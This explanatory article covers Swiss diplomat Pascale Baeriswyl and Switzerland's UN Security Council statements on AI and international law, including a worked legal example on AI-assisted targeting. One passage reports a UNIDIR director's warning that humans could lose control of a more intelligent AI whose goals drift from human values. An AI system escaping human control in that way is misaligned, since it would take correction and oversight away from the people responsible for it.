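# Pascale Baeriswyl and Switzerland's UN Security Council statements on AI and international law

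## Who Pascale Baeriswyl is and whose views she stated

Pascale Baeriswyl (born 1968) is a Swiss diplomat and lawyer who headed Switzerland's mission to the United Nations in New York from June 2020 until 2026. In 2023 and 2024 she also represented Switzerland on the UN Security Council, which has primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has five permanent members and ten elected for two years. On 18 July 2023 it held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI), where Baeriswyl said that existing international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to AI. Other people, including Switzerland's foreign minister, spoke for the country in later debates on the subject, so a Swiss statement on AI is not necessarily hers.

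### Career and present post

Baeriswyl took a degree in private and public law at the University of Basel in 1994, specialising in European law, and a second degree in history, French literature and linguistics in 1998, according to *Curriculum Vitae Pascale Baeriswyl* from Switzerland's Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA). She worked as a legal adviser on domestic violence and sat for three years as a part-time judge on the civil court of the canton of Basel-Stadt. In 2000 she joined the diplomatic service, where one of her first posts was in the Directorate of International Law, the foreign ministry's legal department.

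She was then posted to Hanoi, Bern and Brussels. From 2008 to 2013 she led the political team at the Swiss mission in New York. Switzerland had never held a Council seat, and her job included following the Council as an observer, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss ambassador to UN appointed to Council of Europe*. She then returned to the Directorate of International Law and became its Vice-Director, with the title of ambassador. Her work there covered general international law, treaties, and asset recovery, which means returning money that corrupt officials have hidden abroad. Of her posts, this one is the most relevant to what she later told the Council about AI. The ministry lists no post for her in technology policy or arms control.

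In September 2016 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, appointed Baeriswyl State Secretary of the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. She was the first woman to head the Swiss diplomatic service. In June 2020 she moved to New York as Switzerland's Permanent Representative, or ambassador, to the UN, during the last phase of the Swiss campaign for a Security Council seat.

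She no longer holds that post. On 15 October 2025, the Federal Council named her Permanent Representative to the Council of Europe, in a round of appointments announced in the Swiss FDFA's *New Swiss ambassadors* (2025). The ministry told Swissinfo that the move was a regular transfer, so there is no reason to infer a change of policy. Her successor, Frank Grütter, presented his credentials to the UN Secretary-General on 8 May 2026, according to Swissinfo's *New Swiss ambassador to UN seeks to strengthen International Geneva*. Baeriswyl was due to take over in Strasbourg on 1 September 2026, and the Council of Europe's diary for the next morning listed a *Courtesy visit from Ambassador Pascale BAERISWYL, Permanent Representative of Switzerland* (2026) to present her credentials.

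The Council of Europe is easily confused with bodies that have similar names. It is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the UN and the European Union, and has its own treaty on AI. Many older pages, including an earlier English version of the *Curriculum Vitae Pascale Baeriswyl*, still give Baeriswyl's former title.

### Switzerland's term on the Council

Switzerland joined the UN in 2002 and submitted its candidacy for the Security Council in 2011. The General Assembly elected it on 9 June 2022, with 187 of 190 votes, for a term from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024. The Swiss FDFA's *Switzerland's seat on the UN Security Council* (2025) lists four priorities for the term: building sustainable peace, protecting civilians, climate security and making the Council more effective. AI was not among them, but the ministry's closing review of the term counts a Council text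 on scientific developments among the Swiss achievements.

The presidency of the Council rotates monthly among its members, and Switzerland held it in May 2023 and October 2024. The president sets much of the month's programme and can add a chosen subject to the agenda. This lets an elected member, which has no veto, get the Council to discuss something it might otherwise leave alone. The presidency belongs to the state rather than its ambassador, and a visiting minister often chairs for a day.

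### What the Council's meetings and texts can do

Most of what the public hears from the Council is national statements, in which a representative gives one government's view. Such a statement binds no other state, but it can still matter legally, because customary international law develops from both what states do and what they accept as legally required. In its 2018 conclusions on customary law, the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, included public statements made on behalf of states among the evidence of such acceptance, though one government's speech is only a small part of that evidence.

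A resolution is the Council's strongest instrument. It needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a resolution can bind all of them, though not every resolution does. The International Court of Justice advised in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that one must look closely at a resolution's language before concluding that it is binding, and in many passages the Council only urges or recalls. In May 2024, the Council adopted Resolution 2730, a Swiss draft on the protection of humanitarian and UN personnel in conflict zones.

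Switzerland chose a presidential statement for its initiative on science in October 2024. The Security Council does not vote on such statements. The president reads out a text on behalf of all fifteen members, and any one of them, elected or permanent, can block it by withholding agreement. A presidential statement is weaker than a resolution and does not normally create obligations, but it shows what wording governments that disagree about much else could accept. Its omissions may also suggest what they could not accept.

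Arria-formula meetings are even less formal. They are named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992. Some Council members invite the others, along with outside experts, to an informal discussion that produces no official decision. Albania and the United Arab Emirates convened one on 19 December 2023 to discuss AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation, as previewed in Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The invitation, the UAE and Albanian missions to the UN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was to a meeting "of UN Security Council members" in Conference Room 12. This wording is accurate because the members were not meeting as the Council. Switzerland organised an Arria-formula meeting in May 2024 to demonstrate uses of AI in peace operations.

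In July 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called that month's meeting on AI the first debate on the subject ever held in the Council, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Later in the same meeting, China's ambassador recalled that his country had already brought AI to the Council's attention in 2021. Both were right, because the 2023 meeting was formal, while Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the Chinese event, held on 17 May 2021, among the informal Arria-formula meetings. The Council had also met formally on technology in 2021 and 2022, though not on AI by name.

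### Government policy and personal opinion

A Permanent Representative speaks on her government's instructions. *Briefing sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), the Swiss FDFA's copy of the July 2023 speech, has the heading "Déclaration lue par" ("statement read by"), followed by Baeriswyl's name and title. In the speech, she attributed the commitments to "la Suisse" and referred to "my delegation" when describing practical work with AI.

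It is less certain how far up the government a speech like this went for approval. The FDFA says it took all Security Council decisions of major importance to domestic or foreign policy in close consultation with the Federal Council and parliament's foreign affairs committees. Nobody has shown that a five-minute speech on AI was that important. The ministry may well have settled the text by itself, but the position was official either way.

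Swiss publicity at the time made the same distinction. A news item on A Plus for Peace, a Swiss site about the country's work on the Council, quotes Baeriswyl by name for the remark that AI "can and must serve peace", but attributes the legal point to Switzerland. It also describes Switzerland as reiterating that point, which suggests that the position predated the speech.

Someone, presumably Baeriswyl or a colleague sitting behind her, adapted the prepared text to the two briefings the Council had heard that morning. Baeriswyl said that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had made the need for a common framework very clear. She also repeated a line from Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that AI should never pretend to be human. These additions don't change the legal claim.

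The claim is an institutional position. Seventeen months after Baeriswyl's speech, another Swiss official restated it to the Council and added that Switzerland had emphasised it repeatedly, in the Swiss FDFA's *L'intelligence artificielle et le maintien de la paix* (2024). Baeriswyl's years in the Directorate of International Law make it fairly likely that she fully agrees with the position, but she may privately think that the existing law has serious gaps. She would have read out the same text either way, so the speech is strong evidence of Swiss policy but weak evidence of her personal beliefs.

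### Who spoke for Switzerland on AI

Five Swiss statements between July 2023 and September 2025 matter here.

| Date | Meeting | Speaker for Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | 9381st meeting, on AI's opportunities and risks | Pascale Baeriswyl, Permanent Representative |
| 19 December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation | Not named in the published text |
| 21 October 2024 | 9753rd meeting, on the impact of scientific developments | Ignazio Cassis, foreign minister |
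| 19 December 2024 | 9821st meeting, on AI | Thomas Gürber, Deputy State Secretary |
| 25 September 2025 | 10005th meeting, open debate on AI | Thomas Gürber, Deputy State Secretary (not named in the published Swiss text) |

Baeriswyl spoke in July 2023, according to both the UN record and the Swiss text. She spoke almost entirely in French, so the English sentences that people quote as hers are translations. The two English versions, one in the UN record and an unofficial one from the ministry, differ slightly in wording.

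Switzerland's statement at the Arria-formula meeting of December 2023 is the only one whose speaker is unconfirmed. The heading of the Swiss FDFA's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023) attributes it only to "la Suisse", and the UN does not publish verbatim records of these informal meetings. Baeriswyl or a deputy may have delivered it, so quoting it under her name would be a guess.

Switzerland's statements from October 2024 are the easiest to misattribute, because Baeriswyl presided over the Council that month, as her CV says. On 21 October, however, Cassis came to New York to chair the meeting himself, and he delivered Switzerland's statement. The UN Security Council's *9753rd meeting* (2024) records him first as President and then speaking separately as head of the FDFA. Baeriswyl's office helped prepare the debate, and the concept paper went to the Secretary-General with a letter of 1 October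 from the Permanent Representative of Switzerland.

The UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence*, the UN record for 19 December 2024, names Gürber as Switzerland's speaker. The Swiss text of the speech wrongly gives his title as "Secrétaire d'état". UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Switzerland Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2026) confirms that he was deputy state secretary from 2023 until he moved to Geneva as ambassador to the UN's office there.

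By September 2025 Switzerland had left the Council, and it spoke as a guest in an open debate, where states without a seat may take part. The Swiss FDFA's text of the speech, *Intelligence artificielle et paix et sécurité internationales* (2025), does not name the speaker. In the United Nations' machine-made transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the chair gives the floor to Switzerland's Deputy State Secretary, "Thomas Quiber", and afterwards thanks "Mr. Guiber". Speech recognition got the surname wrong, but the first name and office fit Gürber, and the speech matches the Swiss text almost line by line. The transcript is not an official record, but it is enough to rule out Baeriswyl, who was Switzerland's ambassador in New York at the time.

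### The three bodies of law

In July 2023, Baeriswyl named three parts of international law: the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law. The Swiss statement of September 2025 (Swiss FDFA) names the same three, but the published text of the December 2024 speech (Swiss FDFA) leaves out the Charter.

The UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, forbids states to threaten or use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

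International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, regardless of who started it. Its core is the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. Amin Awad, a former UN official who briefed the UN Security Council in October 2024, credited these treaties with protecting civilians, prisoners of war and aid workers.

Human rights law, most of it in treaties, requires states to respect and protect the rights of people under their authority, such as the rights to life, privacy and freedom of expression. It still applies in wartime, though states may then restrict some of those rights.

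A single military operation can fall under all three. If an army uses software to pick targets, the Charter determines whether the state may use force there, humanitarian law limits whom and what it may strike, and human rights law may restrict how it gathered the personal data that went into the software.

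## July 2023: the claim that existing law applies to AI

The United Kingdom held the Council's presidency in July 2023 and called the meeting to discuss AI's opportunities and risks for peace. Baeriswyl spoke midway through the session. Her legal claim took up a few sentences of a speech mostly about practical uses and dangers of AI.

### The speech

According to the UN Security Council record, Baeriswyl began by quoting Ameca, a humanoid robot that had "spoken" to a journalist two weeks earlier at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. Switzerland organised the summit with the UN's International Telecommunication Union. Baeriswyl said AI could be a challenge because of its speed and "apparent omniscience", but she turned first to what it could do for peace.

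Her main example was an analysis tool that the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich (ETH) was developing for the UN Operations and Crisis Centre. The research began in 2021, according to *Peering into the future of conflict prevention with predictive peacebuilding* (Heilprin, 2025). It applies machine learning to UN peacekeepers' records of violent and other events to try to predict new ones. The ETH researchers described this as a new field with little earlier work to build on. Baeriswyl hoped the tool would help protect civilians and peacekeepers, though how firmly she put it depends on the translation. In the UN's English version, the tool "will explore" AI's potential for peacekeeping, while in the Swiss FDFA translation it "could" do so. The French verb, "pourra", means roughly "will be able to", which falls between the two.

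Baeriswyl gave cyber operations and disinformation as examples of the dangers of AI. Disinformation weakens trust in governments and peace missions. She said AI makes this problem worse but can also help detect false stories and hate speech.

She then made three proposals. The first was a common framework for everyone who develops or uses AI, including governments, companies, civil society and researchers. This proposal included the claim that existing law applies to AI.

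Her second proposal was that AI should be "human-centred", with clear responsibility and accountability. The UN's English version lists "Governments, companies and individuals" as those who must be accountable, but the French original ("les États") and the Swiss translation use "states" instead of "Governments". "States" is the better legal term, because a state remains responsible for a violation after the government that ordered it has left office.

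The third proposal concerned data. If an AI system's data contain gender stereotypes or don't represent the place where it operates, it will give bad advice on keeping the peace. In the ETH project, for example, peacekeepers' records may contain little information about districts that patrols rarely visit, and a model trained on them could wrongly classify those districts as calm because reports are missing. Baeriswyl held both developers and users responsible for preventing such bias.

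The UN's press summary of the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits all three proposals. Its account of Switzerland's statement covers only the robot, the ETH tool and a Swiss initiative on trust and transparency.

### What the legal claim means

Baeriswyl told the Council that AI "does not exist in a normative vacuum" and that existing international law applies to it. She added that Switzerland supported UN work to "reaffirm and clarify" that law and to develop prohibitions and restrictions on lethal autonomous weapon systems. These are weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, although states have not agreed on one definition.

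The remark about a vacuum answers the idea that AI is unregulated until states write a treaty about it. Most of the law of war governs what people do, whatever equipment they use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect and assist people in armed conflict, takes the same view. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* says that the law of war does not explicitly regulate military AI but already rules out some uses, such as AI-enabled chemical weapons. The ICRC also makes clear that "law applies to AI" is shorthand, because the humans who use a system must comply with the law, not the system itself.

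An officer can know that a rule applies without knowing what it requires in a new situation, which is why Baeriswyl also spoke of clarifying the law. States can clarify an existing rule by agreeing on how it applies to new technology, without creating a new one. In the French record (UN Security Council, 2023), Switzerland "s'engage dans" all UN processes that serve this purpose. The phrase can mean "committed to", as in the UN's English version, or "involved in", as in the ministry's translation. The first sounds like a promise and the second like a description, but neither binds Switzerland to a particular result.

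Her call for new rules on autonomous weapons is consistent with the claim that the law already applies, because states have often added a specific ban to a general one. Humanitarian law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, yet states also concluded treaties against blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, as the Swiss Federal Council's *The Implementation of International Humanitarian Law by Switzerland* (2024) notes. A specific ban removes the need to argue over each weapon under the general rule. Baeriswyl did not say which autonomous weapons states should ban, or whether they needed a treaty to do it. Guterres was more definite, telling the Council that his forthcoming policy brief, the New Agenda for Peace, would call for a legally binding instrument by 2026.

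Nobody at the meeting disputed that international law applies to AI. Japan, Albania, Brazil, Ecuador and the United Arab Emirates said something similar, and the United States referred to "applicable international law". The Emirati minister, Omran Sharaf, added that states might need new strategies to apply conventional legal principles to such a fast-moving technology. It was easy to agree on the general claim, but it is harder to say what the law requires of someone using a particular system.

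### The duties in humanitarian law

Three duties matter most when armed forces choose targets. The ICRC explains that distinction requires them to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians.

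Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. What is feasible depends on what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

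Article 36 of the same protocol also requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The Swiss Federal Council describes a review in three stages. Before anyone designs the weapon, legal specialists on the armed forces staff identify the applicable rules. Before the army develops or buys it, they assess whether troops could use it lawfully. Before it enters service, they check the regulations and training. The United States and several other military powers have not joined the protocol, but Switzerland believes all states have at least a general obligation to check their new weapons.

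AI complicates such a review. The ICRC says the review must also cover software that only advises on the use of weapons, and must account for "automation bias", people's tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. Reviewers also need reliable tests, but Clark had told the Council that morning that there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing the most advanced AI systems for misuse and safety.

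Both states and individuals can be held responsible for violations. A state is responsible for those its armed forces commit, regardless of who made their software. Serious violations are war crimes, and states must prosecute the people responsible.

### An invented example: 100 targets, 20 seconds each

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an army's software proposes 100 buildings as military targets, but 10 of them are civilian. An officer has 20 seconds to approve or reject each one, or about 33 minutes for the whole list, and doesn't know which 10 are civilian.

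If the officer approves everything, the army will attack 10 civilian buildings. Suppose a 20-second check catches six of these errors and a one-minute check catches nine. The one-minute check takes 100 minutes in all, 67 more than the 20-second check, and reduces the number of civilian buildings attacked from four to one.

Existing law already settles much of this. The officer may use the software but can't simply defer to it. The ICRC warns against users becoming a "human rubber stamp" and says they must cross-check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence. Even the 90 correct proposals are not yet lawful attacks, because someone still has to judge the likely civilian harm and choose a suitable weapon. Probably no one could do all this in 20 seconds unless others had done much of the work beforehand.

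Whoever set the time limit has duties too. If the buildings are warehouses that will still be there tomorrow, the 20-second limit is a choice and very hard to defend. If rocket crews inside are about to fire on a town, 20 seconds may be all that is feasible. The ICRC recommends that armed forces slow down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. If tests had revealed the 10% error rate, the officer should have known about it, because knowing that one proposal in ten is wrong gives the officer more reason to doubt each one.

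The law does not specify how much checking is enough, and no treaty sets an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of seconds per check. The army might argue that the software spares civilians because its analysts used to get 15 targets in 100 wrong. This is a serious argument, and both the ICRC and Switzerland accept that AI could help protect civilians if people use it carefully. But the duty is to do what is feasible, so an army that improves on its past record can still fall short if a better check was available with little extra effort.

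It is also unclear who would be responsible for the errors. An honest and reasonable mistake, made after all feasible precautions, is generally not a violation. If the 20 seconds were all that was feasible, four civilian buildings could be destroyed without the state or any individual having broken humanitarian law. Criminal liability is narrower still, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and international courts have not fully settled whether recklessness is sufficient. An officer who trusted the software in good faith would probably not be convicted. A commander who knew the error rate and imposed the time limit anyway would be at greater risk of conviction, and the software's developers would be the hardest to hold liable. Baeriswyl's demand for clear accountability addresses this problem, but she did not propose how to divide responsibility among the officer,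 the commander and the developers.

Even the number of errors can be disputed. In views it sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, Switzerland warned that developers could build overly permissive readings of the law into a system, for instance by broadening the definition of a lawful target. Such a system might report no errors, because it would count the 10 civilian buildings as military. In the same paper, Switzerland also mentioned "potential legal gaps" in the military use of AI generally. This goes further than Baeriswyl did in 2023, when she asked for new prohibitions only on autonomous weapons. The system in the example isn't an autonomous weapon, because an officer approves each target, so a treaty on such weapons might not cover it.

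### Where to discuss AI, and how binding the rules should be

The open disagreement at the meeting was over whether the Security Council should deal with AI at all. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the choice of the Council was "not obvious to us" and that links between AI and threats to peace were "somewhat artificial". He had put the question to an AI system and claimed that its answer supported him, although the answer he read out listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats. Polyanskiy also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. His better argument was that the Council would duplicate existing work, since a group of governmental experts was already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and a General Assembly working group was dealing with digital security.

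Brazil and Ghana also had doubts about the Council's role but did not share Russia's scepticism about the risks. Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, thought it was too early to see AI mainly as a security matter, since most of its effects would come from civilian uses. He considered the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, the best place for a long-term discussion. Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, argued that work on principles should not be "the preserve of the Security Council" because all members had an equal stake. By contrast, Malta wanted the Council to push for strong AI governance, and Yi Zeng suggested that it set up a working group.

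Baeriswyl partly answered this by giving the Council and the General Assembly different roles. She said the Council should monitor AI and the threats it may pose to peace, be guided by the Assembly's results on the legal framework, and encourage peace missions to use AI responsibly. She mentioned that her own delegation had used AI for a Council debate and for an exhibition with the Red Cross. This division fits the UN Charter, which gives the Assembly the task of encouraging the development of international law. It also meets much of the Brazilian and Ghanaian objection, since the Council's fifteen members would not be writing rules for all other states.

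The Council had little to guide it in July 2023, because the General Assembly had not yet adopted a resolution devoted to AI. Baeriswyl did not say what the Council should do if a threat arose before the Assembly had agreed on anything. In December 2024, the Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI systems. The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* later urged states to discuss military AI in both the Council and the Assembly.

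States also disagreed about how binding any new rules should be. Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, called ethical principles "indispensable but not sufficient" and wanted a legally binding international framework for AI, as well as a ban on autonomous weapons that lack sufficient human control. Jeffrey DeLaurentis of the United States instead invited all states to endorse a political declaration on the military use of AI, under which a human chain of command would remain accountable. Such a declaration creates no legal obligations, so states can endorse it quickly, but nobody can enforce it.

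Switzerland's position was between theirs. Like Ecuador, Baeriswyl wanted new restrictions on autonomous weapons, but for AI in general she relied on existing law and a "common framework" whose legal form she did not specify. A framework that includes companies and researchers could hardly be an ordinary treaty, since normally only states and international organisations join treaties.

### Existential risk

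Other speakers went much further in describing the dangers. Guterres said that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Yi Zeng said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, proposed an intergovernmental treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

Baeriswyl did not mention the subject. She quoted Yi Zeng, but only his line about AI pretending to be human. Her speech was short, so the omission does not show that Switzerland dismissed the risk. But her claim that existing law applies to AI helps less with this risk than with targeting. Humanitarian law, the most detailed of the three bodies of law she named, applies only in armed conflict, so it would not govern a company that lost control of a dangerous system in peacetime. Human rights law obliges states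 to protect life, but no treaty in 2023 specified what that required for the most powerful AI models.

### The December 2023 statement on disinformation

Switzerland returned to disinformation at the Arria-formula meeting of 19 December 2023. In its statement, published by the Swiss FDFA, it again called AI a double-edged sword. As an example of AI's benefits, it cited "Bot Dog", an algorithm that detects hate speech, which the Swiss women's organisation Alliance F had worked on with ETH and the University of Zurich.

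In this statement, Switzerland also applied human rights law to measures against disinformation, which Baeriswyl had not done in July. It said that such measures must respect freedom of expression, opinion and information, and that these rights also protect ideas that "may shock and disturb". A government that used a detection tool to silence lawful criticism could therefore violate human rights law, even if the tool worked as designed. Switzerland added that some areas needed regulation, citing the New Agenda for Peace, but did not specify the rules it wanted.

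## 2024: the Swiss presidency and the attempt to write the law into a Council text

In its second year on the Council, Switzerland tried to get the other members to agree on a written text. It convened an informal meeting on science in May 2024 and used its October presidency to negotiate a presidential statement. Early drafts largely repeated the legal position Baeriswyl had stated in July 2023, but only part of it remained in the final text.

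### The May meeting and the machine-written reports

Thomas Gürber chaired the Arria-formula meeting of 17 May 2024, which was about science in general. According to the summary in Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on “Unlocking the Potential of Science for Peace and Security”* (2024), Switzerland argued in its concept note that machine learning could give the Council better information and help peacekeepers carry out their mandates.

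Switzerland invited three speakers. Henrietta Fore, a former head of UNICEF, sat on the board of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss-founded body that tries to foresee scientific advances. In her remarks, *Unlocking the Potential of Science for Peace and Security*, Fore (2024) warned that new technology was also changing how wars are fought. Lieutenant General Mohan Subramanian commanded the UN force in South Sudan. Sascha Langenbach of ETH used machine learning to predict conflict from data that UN missions collect, the kind of work Baeriswyl had described to the Council ten months earlier.

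In the opening speech, *Unlocking the Power of Science for Peace and Security* (2024), Switzerland argued that reliable knowledge builds trust between states and that Council members have a particular responsibility to respect the integrity of scientific evidence in their debates. The speech did not mention international law.

Switzerland also backed its argument with a practical experiment. It worked with Diplo Foundation, a non-profit that Switzerland and Malta established, to produce AI-written reports on ten Council meetings. Switzerland explained that the Council met for about 600 hours in 2023 and that the official records can take weeks to appear. The foundation's system, DiploGPT, transcribes speech, then searches and summarises the text. The partners trained it on the transcripts of roughly 20 Council meetings and on the New Agenda for Peace. Each report has a transcript and summaries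 by speaker and theme, and a chatbot answers questions about all ten meetings.

A later Swiss web page seems to suggest that this tool was shown at the May meeting. The finished version cannot have been shown then, because it includes a debate held on 24 October 2024. Switzerland may have shown an early version in May, but the opening speech does not mention one.

The home page, Diplo Foundation's *Unlocking UN Security Council meetings with AI*, warns that the reports may contain errors and gaps, and strongly recommends checking them against the official record or the UN's video. In the July 2023 transcript, Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting* on artificial intelligence, Guterres refers to "Lethal Autonomous Women's Systems", and his call to ban lethal autonomous weapons appears as a call to prohibit "little or most weapons systems". A stray passage about the United States and climate change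 interrupts his proposal for a UN body on AI. Baeriswyl's sentences about the law are intact, but the page attributes them only to "Switzerland". The October 2024 report, Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting* on scientific developments, calls Cassis the "President of Switzerland", but he was president of the Council.

### The briefing of 21 October

The concept note for the October briefing, which went out with a letter from Baeriswyl, focused on neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or stimulate the nervous system. Its questions for members included which rules states needed to create or strengthen, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing on “Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments”* (2024).

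Two of the briefers, the neurosurgeon Jocelyne Bloch and the neuroscientist Grégoire Courtine, had built such a device. They described a "digital bridge" that lets some paralysed people walk again. One implant records brain activity, AI decodes the movement the patient intends, and a second implant stimulates the spinal cord. Courtine told the UN Security Council that his patients could also steer a drone by thought alone. He expected healthy people to use such interfaces one day, possibly for military purposes.

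In his speech, Cassis said that neurotechnology would soon improve soldiers' precision, endurance and tolerance of pain. Combined with AI, he said, it would allow "ultra-fast decision-making", which raised questions about who controls decisions in war and how to ensure "the applicability of the Geneva Conventions".

Suppose a soldier's implant passes an intention to an armed drone within a fraction of a second, and software chooses the target that best fits that intention. Humanitarian law requires targets to be verified. The officer in the earlier example had 20 seconds to verify each one, but this soldier has no time to do so, and it isn't clear when the soldier decided. Cassis offered no answer and proposed no new rule for such weapons.

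Cassis's call to ensure the law's "applicability" fits the Swiss position a little awkwardly. If existing law already applies, as Baeriswyl had said, there is no need to ensure its applicability, and the difficulty is getting states to comply with it. The French text, Cassis's *Anticiper l’impact des développements scientifiques sur la paix et la sécurité internationales* (2024), also uses "applicabilité", so the word is not a translation error. He probably meant application in practice, since he went on to ask how to make states respect the Charter and humanitarian law. Before the meeting, Switzerland, Slovenia and Sierra Leone had also told the press that humanitarian law and human rights law apply to scientific developments and their use. The UN press summary, *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024), reports his remark about fast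 decisions but leaves out the Geneva Conventions.

Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), raised a different danger, that humans could lose control of artificial general intelligence. He used the term to mean AI that can learn and apply knowledge across many fields, much as people do, and he expected significant advances in it over the next decade and beyond. He warned that humans might be unable to constrain a system more intelligent than themselves, and that its goals might not stay aligned with human values. He said many experts considered loss of control a concrete and plausible risk, and he called the threat existential.

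The head of a UN institute had explicitly warned the Council of existential risk. Cassis did not take this up, and according to the full record, no other Council member mentioned general AI. Their silence is weak evidence of what they thought, because delegations usually arrive with prepared speeches and the concept note had directed them to neurotechnology.

China came closest. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI must remain under human control at all times and that states must prevent "autonomous killing by machines". He blamed AI-driven algorithms for destruction and civilian deaths in Gaza and Lebanon, and called for condemnation of any misuse of technology that violates humanitarian law. He supported gradually bringing science and technology into the Council's work. He spent much of the rest of his speech attacking countries that restrict technology exports in the name of national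 security.

Russia repeated its 2023 argument that other bodies were already dealing with these subjects. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, added biological agents to the list and said it would be premature for the Council to pre-empt those bodies' results. He also said the Council's role was not to discuss "a new generation of soldiers". One of the bodies he cited, a General Assembly working group, had a mandate to study how international law applies to digital technology. He was therefore objecting to where states discussed the law, and he did not deny that it applies.

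Dorothy Shea, speaking for the United States, cited a General Assembly resolution under which states should design and use AI consistently with the Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She did not mention humanitarian law in connection with AI. She spent more time on a draft resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, which Russia had blocked earlier that year, and said the Council had to address existing risks while it watched for new ones.

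### From the Swiss draft to the adopted text

Switzerland circulated its first draft of the presidential statement on 4 October. According to Security Council Report, an independent organisation that tracks the Council's negotiations, diplomats then met once in person and continued by email.

The final stage was a silence procedure, in which the drafter circulates a text with a deadline and the text counts as agreed if nobody objects in time. If a member objects, or "breaks silence", the drafter has to revise the text or persuade the objector. Members broke silence three times. On 19 October, two days before the briefing, another version was circulating with a deadline of Monday morning, 21 October, and a revised draft passed that day.

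| Subject | Early Swiss drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| What must comply with the law | The development, deployment and use of scientific advances and data | "Scientific developments" |
| Law named | International law, including the Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law | International law, including the Charter |
| Ethics | Responsible and ethical use, guided by equity and solidarity | No equivalent passage |
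| Task for the Secretary-General | Consider scientific advances in conflict prevention and mission planning, and brief the Council every year | None |

Switzerland removed the references to humanitarian law and human rights law at the request of one member, and the whole paragraph on the Secretary-General at the request of one member. Security Council Report does not name the country in either case, and it is unclear whether the same one made both requests. At least six members, including China and the United Kingdom, mentioned humanitarian law in the debate that morning, and Slovenia called for a clear consensus that it applies. The speeches do not show who made the requests, because a government can accept a body of law and still object to listing it in a particular text.

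Other changes were additions. Several members wanted more about the gap between rich and poor countries, and the final text supports training and voluntary technology transfers. One member asked that the text acknowledge the General Assembly's work.

Cassis had recommended that the Secretary-General inform the Council regularly, perhaps through an annual briefing, but the text the Council adopted hours later did not provide for one. Geiss had suggested something similar. The omission mattered less because the Secretary-General already reported to member states on science and security, and the General Assembly had asked him in September to continue. But an annual briefing would have put the subject on the Council's own calendar, whether or not a future president chose it.

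Baeriswyl, not Cassis, presided over the adoption. The afternoon record, UN Security Council's *9754ª sesión* (2024), lists her as president. The video, United Nations' *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security* (2024), lasts two minutes and 15 seconds, so she probably announced the agreement without reading the full text aloud. The text is the Council's and should not be quoted as hers.

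### What the Council committed itself to

In the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the members acknowledge that scientific developments "must be consistent with international law". The only part of international law that sentence names is the Charter's purposes and principles. The acknowledgement still has some value because all five permanent members accepted it, and another state can quote it to any of them that claims a new technology falls outside the law.

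The cut did not change which law binds states, and the Geneva Conventions apply whether or not the Council mentions them. "International law" without qualification includes humanitarian law and human rights law, and "including" introduces an example, not a complete list. The text also still covers human rights indirectly, because promoting respect for them is one of the Charter's purposes. It has no similar indirect reference to humanitarian law, although that is the body of law that deals most fully with choosing targets.

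The change from "development, deployment and use" to "scientific developments" may matter more. As with AI, the law binds whoever uses a scientific development, not the development itself. The earlier wording covered an army that uses a lawful invention unlawfully. Readers can still infer this from the adopted sentence, but it is no longer stated.

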